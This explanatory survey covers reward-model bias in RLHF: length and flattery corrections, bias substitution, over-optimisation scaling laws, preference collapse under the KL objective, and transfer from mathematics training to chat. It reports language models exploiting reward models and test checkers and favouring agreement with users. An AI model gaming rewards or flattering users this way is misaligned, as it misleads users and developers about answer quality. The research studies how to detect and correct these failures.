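Fein and colleagues' correction works on the reward model's activations, the list of numbers h that it computes from an answer just before scoring it. They subtracted the average activations for concise correct answers from the average for verbose ones, which gives a direction p that roughly represents length. They then removed that component from every new answer:

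h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

The reward model scores the result as usual. The correction needs no retraining and works on bias in either direction. It largely closed the gap in three of the four newer models, and accuracy on short answers changed by less than one point in all four. In a more practical test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, and the correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

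The same method failed on flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong guess to the prompt. The five reward models then favoured agreeing with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong guesses only when it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. Agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer, so the reward model has to check whether the user is right rather than just ignore agreement.

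A correction can also appear to succeed if it is tested only on the cases it helps. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, has an Easy set, where the better answer also has the richer style, and a Hard set, where the better answer is plainer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested a correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. For one reward model, it raised accuracy on the Hard set from 50% to 80% but lowered accuracy on the Easy set from 88% to 60%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, and the model now favored plain answers instead of elaborate ones.

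### Biases that move to another feature

Suppose a reward model favours both long answers and confident ones. A length penalty stops the language model from gaining reward through length, but the model can still gain reward by sounding confident. The penalty may even strengthen that incentive, because hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" make answers longer. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call this redirection of training pressure "bias substitution".

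They demonstrated it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a penalty from each reward:

corrected reward = reward − λ · (tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, leaving out a 10-token hedge adds 0.8 points. The experiment included four training runs at each of three values of λ. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the largest penalty.

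| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes in both. Measured flattery did not change significantly.

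Redirected pressure may not explain the whole result. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while trivia accuracy fell by 15, and pressure to be brief might also lead a model to leave out necessary reasoning. The reward model in this experiment already penalised long correct answers in Fein and colleagues' test, so the researchers were adding a second length penalty, and part of the damage may be over-correction. A smaller penalty should fix over-correction, while redirected pressure calls for a reward model that scores confidence properly.

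The warning about testing is well supported either way. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published length correction and found that it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to many prompts. But a developer who uses a reward model to choose an answer compares answers to the same prompt. In that comparison, all four newer reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before it. With one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen mathematics answers fell by 3.6 points.

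They also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it or went too far, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and changes only the language model being trained. The same correction succeeds with one language model and does harm with another, because each starts from different answers and so learns different ways to raise its reward.

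The remedy is to measure what happens after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model with at least two different language models, either in a short training run or to pick the best of several answers. The evaluator should then compare the answers' true quality, length, confidence and flattery with those of answers produced using the uncorrected reward model. This test can rule out substitution only among the features that the evaluator measures. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough reported evidence to pass, including Fein and colleagues' method, which comes from some of the same researchers. Most of these corrections may still work. Twelve papers showed better results after optimisation but didn't report whether other biases had grown.

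### The case for newer corrections

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of earlier corrections, which target a bias chosen in advance and apply the same edit everywhere. BiasReducer changes only the reward model's last step, where a list of weights turns the activations into a score. It first learns a direction for each of several features from natural differences between answers and from deliberate rewrites. It then finds how far it can shift the weights away from each direction before accuracy on ordinary preference pairs drops by more than a set amount. Given a new set of answers, it estimates which features affect the scores most and applies the edits for those features, without needing to know which answers people preferred.

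Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard set, 18.0 points on a set of Arena comparisons in which style conflicts with people's choices, and 6.9 points on a third test of bias. The combined edits beat both retraining methods that Liu and colleagues tried. They also used one edited reward model to select answers and to train two small language models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting answers to be less wordy, less flattering, and of about the same quality.

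These results justify trying BiasReducer, but they don't rule out over-correction. A reward model that preferred plain answers too strongly would also do well on the Hard set, as the length correction did in Shinoda and colleagues' test. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but the figures for the Easy set would be better evidence. On the Arena comparisons, the edited reward models' average accuracy rose from about 33% to 51%. The training test used the one that had improved most on those comparisons, so the others may do less well. The test looked beyond length, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, but a full check would also include confidence and factual accuracy.

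Shinoda and colleagues' own method is more cautious, altering less than 2% of the neurons. They found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with features such as length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fixed their activity at its typical value. Accuracy on the Easy set hardly changed, but accuracy on the Hard set rose by only 2 points for one reward model and fell by 1 for another, so the method avoids a trade-off mostly because it changes very little.

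The choice between a cautious and a strong correction may depend on how the developer measures success. Shinoda and colleagues used several versions of a reward model to label preference pairs, then trained a Llama model on each set with DPO. The Llama model trained on the uncorrected reward model's labels had a raw win rate of 49.7% on AlpacaEval and a length-controlled rate of 37.8%. A simple length penalty lowered the raw rate to 46.9% but raised the length-controlled rate to 44.0%, while the neuron method raised both slightly, to 51.2% and 39.5%.

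### Over-optimisation

Even a reward model without an obvious bias makes mistakes, and a language model that is optimised hard enough against it will exploit them. The reward then keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Measuring this curve with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the large one scored the language model's answers.

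They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, but the selected answers still have different probabilities from ordinary ones, so they have a KL divergence from the starting model. If no two answers have the same score, it is:

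KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n · u^(n−1). KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84.

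Gao and colleagues define the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence. They found that true quality follows these curves:

- Best-of-n: true score = d(a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method, and this b is not the weight on the KL penalty. The first term is the gain from optimisation, and the second is the growing loss from the reward model's mistakes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

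The table uses invented values for best-of-n, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| n | KL | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the possible gain, and using more than 148 lowers quality. Gao and colleagues chose the formula based on results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

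Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its errors are unrelated to quality, vary as much as quality does, and, like quality, follow a normal distribution. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. Higher-scoring answers would still tend to be better, but by less than the difference in scores. For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse among the unusual answers that optimisation finds. A preference for length could cause this, since a little more detail helps but a lot of padding doesn't.

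Larger reward models and more training data raised the true scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but reached its peak true score at almost the same distance. The KL penalty made training stop at a shorter distance, much as ending the run early would, but it didn't improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

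In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a reward model stood in for people, and it was the same type as the reward models it trained. Any fault they shared would count as quality, so the experiment may understate the problem. The constants also don't transfer to other reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. A developer would need such a law to decide how many labels to buy.

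DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits win rates, judged by GPT-4, after DPO and similar methods. Adding a length correction to training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

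A developer can't use the training reward to decide when to stop training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the run looks healthy because reward is rising, while results on other evaluations peak and then decline. Developers can instead save checkpoints, have people or an independent judge compare them, and keep the best one. The judge should not share the reward model's training data, or it may make the same mistakes.

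### Why a checker's errors are easier to find

Language models can also exploit checkers, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found when they based the reward for programs on only the two easiest tests. But they could count the wrong programs because they had a fuller set of tests. If a program fails on even one input, it is wrong, and the original tests missed the mistake. Anyone can repeat the check, and adding that input to the tests catches the same mistake in every later program. The new test never rejects a correct program, provided the expected output is right.

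An error in a reward model is harder to establish. Showing that the model overrates long answers required rewritten pairs and a vote among people who seldom all agreed. Correcting the error can also change scores that were already accurate, as the collapse on RM-Bench's Easy set shows.

This advantage covers only what the checker tests. A correctness checker, for example, would not have detected the narrower grammar that Clark and colleagues' length penalty produced. Developers often add other terms, such as a length penalty, to a verifiable reward, and Lamparth and colleagues' analysis applies to those combined rewards too.

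## Why optimising a preference score narrows the answers

A reward model with no bias towards length or flattery can still make a language model's answers more alike. At the settings developers usually choose, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring answer, even when its lead is small. Real training doesn't follow this solution exactly, and some narrowing has other causes.

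### The best policy under the RLHF objective

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective can be written as a sum over possible answers:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best π. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one answer's probability means lowering another's. At the optimum no such transfer can improve the objective, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. Differentiating with respect to π(y) gives that worth:

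r(y) − β [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] = a constant

Solving for π(y) gives the formula behind the earlier example of a reward model that slightly favours length:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z:

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

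The ratio between two answers' probabilities therefore depends only on their ratio in the reference model, the gap between their rewards, and β. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that this policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of all policies with at least as high an average reward. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee variety, because dropping one of two equally common answers adds only 0.69 to it, as in the earlier example of plain and lush openings.

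### From a modest majority to near-unanimity

Suppose the reference model writes two endings to a story equally often, and 62% of people prefer the first. An accurate reward model scores the first ending log(62/38), or about 0.5 points, higher than the second. With β = 0.1, the best policy makes the first ending exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, times as likely as the second, so it writes the first ending 99.3% of the time.

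The table shows why the objective favours this, with the second ending's reward set to 0 and the first's to 0.5.

| How often the model writes the first ending | Average reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the reference model) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 62% (people's own split) | 0.310 | 0.003 | 0.307 |
| 99.3% (the optimum) | 0.497 | 0.065 | 0.431 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.069 | 0.431 |

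Each time the model writes the second ending instead of the first, it loses half a point of reward, no matter how often it has already written the first. Only the penalty discourages repetition, and at β = 0.1 it is so weak that the model loses less than a thousandth of a point by never writing the second ending.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, turned this into a general rule for two answers. If a share p of people prefer an answer, and the reward model has learned that share exactly, the best policy under either RLHF or DPO is:

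π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

They report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. For two answers that start out equally likely, the rule gives:

| People who prefer the first answer | Its share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 62% | 62% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

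The 51% row could describe two synonyms that people like about equally. Slocum and colleagues point out that a trained model would still settle on one of them.

The paper that introduced Soft Preference Learning attributes the narrowing to the KL penalty, which combines two terms with the same weight, β. One term rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers (entropy), and the other rewards it for writing answers that the reference model finds likely. A developer who lowers β to let the model improve therefore also lowers the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives each term its own weight.

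Removing the penalty would make narrowing worse, although this criticism of its design is fair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the result that, with no penalty, the best policy always writes the single highest-scoring answer, which Xiao and colleagues called "preference collapse". The penalty limits narrowing, but only weakly at the usual values of β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model can write keeps some probability. This is true for any β above zero, but in the 80% row the minority's answer keeps a probability of only 0.0001% at β = 0.1, so a user would see it about once in a million tries.

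### Rare answers when rewards are equal

A checker gives every right answer the same reward, so the reward can't reflect a majority preference among them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best policy then keeps any two right answers in exactly the proportions they had in the reference model, because the exponential in the ratio formula is 1 when r(A) equals r(B).

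Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra 9% of the time and by geometry 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 90%. With a reward of 1 for right answers and β = 0.1, the best policy uses algebra about 90% of the time and geometry about 10%. Geometry is ten times as common as before, but still a ninth as common as algebra. Lowering β further reduces the remaining errors but doesn't change that ratio. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference model never gets the problem right, the best policy is the reference model itself.

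When rewards differ, β determines whether a common answer or a better but rarer one ends up more likely. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one answer a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, and made the first about 6.7 times as likely in the reference model. The formula predicts that the better answer becomes more likely than the common one when β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

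The paper's title suggests that training removes variety by design. That description fits when rewards are unequal and β is small. When rewards are equal, the effect is milder because the best policy keeps the reference model's mixture of answers. If the reference model used algebra and geometry equally often, the best policy would too. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so they count a policy as collapsed even if it only inherited an uneven mixture from the reference model.

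The result also rests on the assumptions that the model can represent any set of probabilities, that training reaches the best one, and that the rewards are exactly equal. A checker can give equal rewards, but a reward model almost never gives two stories the same score.

### How training can overshoot the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both, and its answers narrowed more than the formula implies. Under the formula, the best policy would keep the starting model's proportions. Instead, across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model writing only one of the numbers. In most of these runs it wrote 1, which the starting model already favoured, and in the rest it presumably wrote 2.

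Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They consider training in very small steps, without a KL penalty, and show that the ratio between two answers changes at this rate:

rate of change of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the reward minus the current average reward. Two right answers have the same advantage, but training reinforces the more probable one more often because the model writes it more often.

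Suppose right answer A starts at 30%, right answer B at 10%, and a single wrong answer at 60%. The average reward is 0.4, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.6. The log ratio of A to B grows at 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.12, so A's lead widens. Under the equation, by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, A is at about 95% and B at 4%. At the same error rate, a policy that kept the original proportions of A to B would have A at 74% and B at 25%.

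Sinha and colleagues' claim that this collapse is inevitable applies only to training without a penalty. With a penalty, there is a single best policy, which keeps the ratio of 3 to 1, and the penalty pulls the model back towards it. A small β makes that pull weak, and training may stop before the pull has had much effect. This would explain the runs in which the model wrote only one number. In a separate test on a grid with four equally good targets, Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO put most of its probability on one target, even with a bonus for variety.

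### The preference for familiar text

People's preferences may narrow the answers even when no answer is better than the others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have met before, and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They call the resulting preference "typicality bias" and represent it by adding a term to the reward:

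r(x, y) = true quality + α · log π_ref(y|x)

The more likely the reference model is to write an answer, the more familiar the answer presumably looks, and α measures how much labellers reward that. Putting this reward into the solution of the RLHF objective gives:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality / β)

Suppose four jokes are equally good, and the reference model produces them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Without the bias, the best policy would keep those shares. If α/β is 2, the best policy cubes them, giving 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. Dividing by their total of 0.1 gives 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. A reward model that reproduced the labellers' preferences perfectly would still have this effect, and Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more preference data wouldn't remove it.

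To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

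These estimates can't go straight into the exponent 1 + α/β because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the whole-answer figure is 200 times the average. The odds are easier to interpret. In the matched pairs, a one-standard-deviation lead in average log probability multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. If a reward model learned the lower figure and training reached the optimum at β = 0.1, the odds of producing the more familiar answer rather than the other would be multiplied by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33.

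There is good evidence that labellers favour text to which base models assign high probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models, and the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. Those pairs were not matched for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

It is less clear that familiarity is the reason. Base models also give low probability to clumsy or rambling text, and two equally correct answers can differ in how clearly they are written. Part of α may therefore measure a preference for good writing. The estimate also doesn't show how much narrowing the bias causes. To find out, researchers could train one model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs matched for familiarity, then compare the variety of their answers.

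### One right answer and many good ones

When a question has one right answer, amplifying the majority mostly helps. If 62% of labellers recognise the right answer and the rest make a mistake, the trained model gives the right answer 99.3% of the time. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own preference data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably largely because of random error. They compare the effect to a majority vote.

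Their mathematics results fit this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with ordinary DPO and with versions designed to keep more variety, then gave each up to 128 attempts at problems from two benchmarks. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard ones, the more varied versions did better with many attempts, and on the hard grade-school problems the best of them was 10% ahead after 128 attempts. Concentrating on one method hurts on hard problems because the favoured method may be wrong. It also hurts whenever most labellers prefer a plausible mistake.

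*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies models' tendency to agree with users, adds that optimisation changes behaviour little where the starting model is already nearly certain. The model's answers to simple factual questions therefore have little variety to lose, while its stories can lose more because the request leaves the setting, characters and ending open.

The 38% who prefer the other ending aren't making a mistake either, so removing that ending doesn't correct an error. Many such choices together can make whole stories nearly identical. Suppose a story involves ten independent choices between two options, each with the same 62% majority, and the reference model writes all 1,024 combinations equally often. At β = 0.1, the best policy makes the majority's choice all ten times in 93.5% of its stories.

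This would look like progress if measured by win rate. If answers differ only in which of two endings they use, a model that always writes the popular one wins 62% of the comparisons in which the reference model writes the other, and ties when both write the same one. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is 56%.

### How closely real training follows the theory

Developers usually stop training before it reaches the optimum. In the first application of RLHF to language models, researchers adjusted β during training. According to RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, they chose a target for the KL divergence, raised β when the model exceeded it and lowered β when the model fell short. Such a limit reduces narrowing but doesn't rule it out. Making a model always pick one of two equally likely options adds at most 0.69 to the divergence, so a target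 of 10 would leave room to do this for 14 such choices.

A more realistic experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues produced much less narrowing than the optimum would suggest. They used a reward model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real users' requests. With ordinary GRPO, the average number of distinct answers to a creative prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error. Variety measured by embeddings fell by about 12%. The chat model's earlier post-training may already have removed much of its variety, leaving less for this stage to remove.

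Much narrowing also happens during SFT, which involves no preference score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model continue poems. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Optimising a preference score could explain at most the second drop, which is less than a third of the total, though DPO removed about half of the variety that remained after SFT.

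Yue and colleagues, among others, found that models trained with verifiable rewards lose the ability to solve some problems. The theory does not explain this either. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the best policy raises the probability of every right answer that the reference model can write, so pass@k should never fall. Training without a penalty, as in Sinha and colleagues' equation, also raises the total probability of a right answer, although it favours the more common one. But both analyses treat each problem separately. In a real model, reinforcing the use of algebra on one problem can make the model less likely to use geometry on another problem that only geometry solves, as in Liu's theorem about competing strategies.

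Preference tuning can also fail in a way unrelated to what people prefer. *ECHO* (2026) traces one kind of collapse to a shift in the model's final internal state that affects preferred and rejected answers alike. Preference losses compare the two answers, so they barely penalise a change common to both. If the shift grows large enough, it pushes one token above those the base model would have chosen. A model can still rank new pairs of answers accurately while its own writing collapses. Across the study's runs, models with higher ranking accuracy tended to get lower scores from an external judge (correlation −0.78).

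## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones

A model that developers train only on mathematics may also start to give better advice. If such gains carry over reliably, a company can concentrate its training on mathematics and code and expect open-ended answers to improve too. If they don't, open-ended answers will fall further behind until developers train models on them directly. In experiments on small models, part of the gain carries over, mostly early in training. There is less evidence about the largest commercial models, and people interpret it differently.

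### Separating the prompts from the reward

A model trained on mathematics with a checker differs from one trained on chat with a reward model in both its prompts and its reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, and made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project.

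A rule-based checker graded the math answers, and a small language model compared answers to the web questions with the known correct answers. The reward model could score answers to any prompt and was never given a correct answer. The last two columns show win rates against older versions of GPT-4, and the AlpacaEval win rate is corrected for length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
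|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The final mathematics scores were within about two points of one another. The chat run matched the mathematics run on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat run's prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The mathematics run, which used the checker, scored slightly higher on harder problems, with 14.3% against 11.7% on three years of AIME exams.

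In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training with the mathematics checker alone improved performance on open-ended tasks, though less than the chat run did. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, which was 45% of the chat run's gain, and achieved 71% of the chat run's gain on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that gains on open-ended tasks require a reward model.

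The prompts also mattered more than the reward. On mathematics prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, but keeping the reward model and switching from mathematics to chat prompts added 26.9. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways that matter to a reader, which gives the reward model little basis for ranking them. Answers to the web questions leave more room for explanation, and on those prompts replacing the checker with the reward model added 12.7 points.

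### Where the checker's help runs out

The mathematics run scored 3.0% on AlpacaEval after one pass through its prompts, 27.2% after five and 29.9% after fifteen. Over the last ten passes it gained less than 3 points, while the chat run gained almost 19. Because the mathematics run made most of its gain early, the improvement seems to have come from the model learning a few general habits.

One such habit is finishing an answer. The base model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, and the mathematics-trained model on 3.2%. This habit may also explain part of the mathematics gains. Yin and colleagues attribute those gains to fewer reasoning errors, which fell from 26.6% to about 20% of answers, but they counted endless repetition as a reasoning error. Learning to hold a conversation is not enough by itself, though. When they fine-tuned the base model on 5,000 ordinary conversations,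 its AlpacaEval score fell to 2.6%, perhaps because those conversations were poor examples to imitate.

In the same experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, training with the checker helped much less. Training on mathematics raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%, while training with the reward model on chat prompts raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%. None of the runs improved the model's mathematics by much, so this is a weak test of whether large gains in mathematics carry over. But the result fits the idea that a checker improves open-ended answers mainly while a model is still learning to answer at all. When developers apply verifiable rewards after SFT, the model has already passed that stage.

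Training on more checkable questions doesn't seem to raise the limit. Another group's General-Reasoner-4B started from the same base model and was trained on about 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many, yet scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval. The comparison is rough because its training also differed in other ways.

The experiment bears on a guess by the AI researcher Jacob Pfau, who suggested in a forum comment that learning a task from nearby checkable problems takes about 3 to 10 times as many samples as training on it directly. His example was practising olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer. Part of the experiment fits this guess, since 1,000 chat prompts with a reward model produced about the same AlpacaEval score (34.8%) as 5,000 web questions with a checker (35.1%). If the ratio were fixed, however, General-Reasoner's 230,000 questions should have helped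 as much as tens of thousands of chat prompts. Pfau himself expects diminishing returns, and general conversation is further from mathematics than judging proofs is.

### Training on both kinds of task

Companies train models on both kinds of task, so it matters whether the two interfere. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts and used one reward model to score all the answers, the model scored 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. When a checker scored the mathematics answers instead, MATH500 rose to 81.0% and AlpacaEval fell to 46.5%, while Arena-Hard barely changed. In that run, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scores of 0 and 1, so the lower AlpacaEval score may reflect how they balanced the rewards.

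They also trained in two stages, each as long as one of the original runs:

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4% | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| Chat, then web questions | 79.6% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2% | 48.8% | 80.3% |
| Web questions, then chat | 80.0% | 50.1% | 81.6% |

Training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score by 9 points, which is consistent with the view that rewards for mathematics and code worsened GPT-5.2's prose. But the Arena-Hard score did not fall, and training on web questions after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score by less than a point. The AlpacaEval score was even lower when chat training came last, which is hard to explain as mathematics overwriting a chat skill.

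AlpacaEval may be an unsteady measure here. In the chat run, its length-corrected win rate rose from 45.1% to 61.2% between the tenth and fifteenth passes, while the uncorrected rate rose by only 10 points. However, two runs of the same mixture differed by 1.5 points. The experiment therefore offers some evidence of interference, on one of two benchmarks, but no evidence that training on checkable tasks makes a model worse at conversation than its base model.

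### Shared tastes and unmeasured variety

The chat-trained model wrote longer answers than the checker-trained ones, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval against about 440. But length and formatting explain little of its lead. When Arena-Hard scores were adjusted for style, the chat run scored 77.0% and the mathematics run scored 62.8%, a gap of 14 points, compared with 15 without style control.

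A harder problem is that the judge, the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct, may like the same things as the reward model. Yin and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models again:

| Training | AlpacaEval: Qwen2, Gemini | Arena-Hard: Qwen2, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, checker | 29.9%, 8.9% | 64.2%, 32.8% |
| Web questions, checker | 35.1%, 11.4% | 65.9%, 32.9% |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2%, 21.9% | 79.4%, 40.5% |

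With Gemini as the judge, the chat-trained model still led, but by much less. Gemini gave all three models low scores, which narrows the gaps between them, so the odds of winning are a fairer comparison. On AlpacaEval, the chat-trained model's odds were 3.7 times the mathematics-trained model's with the Qwen2 judge and 2.9 times with Gemini. On Arena-Hard, they were 2.1 times and 1.4 times. The order of the models stayed the same, but the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the judge, and no people judged any of these answers. Using smaller reward models didn't address this, since they were trained on the same preference data.

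The models are also small. The pattern held on an 8-billion-parameter base model, where the run trained with the mathematics checker scored 35.6% on AlpacaEval and the chat run scored 63.6%, but that model is still far below commercial scale.

The study's largest gap is that it did not directly measure the variety of the models' outputs. The runs had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, which makes a loss of variety more likely, and win rates would not reveal one. The closest available measure is pass@k on mathematics. Over all 90 AIME problems, the chat-trained model solved 36.7% within 32 attempts and the base model 33.3%. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model solved 11 of 30 problems, the mathematics-trained model 9 and the chat-trained model 8. Thirty problems are too few to establish a loss, and pass@k on mathematics does not measure variety in stories.

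### Reasoning before a chat answer

Training on checkable tasks has also taught models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and this habit might help with an essay outline or a meal plan even if rewarding correct mathematics doesn't. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 requests from real users. The models reasoned before answering, and a reward model scored only the final answer. For each model, they trained a counterpart the same way, except that it answered directly.

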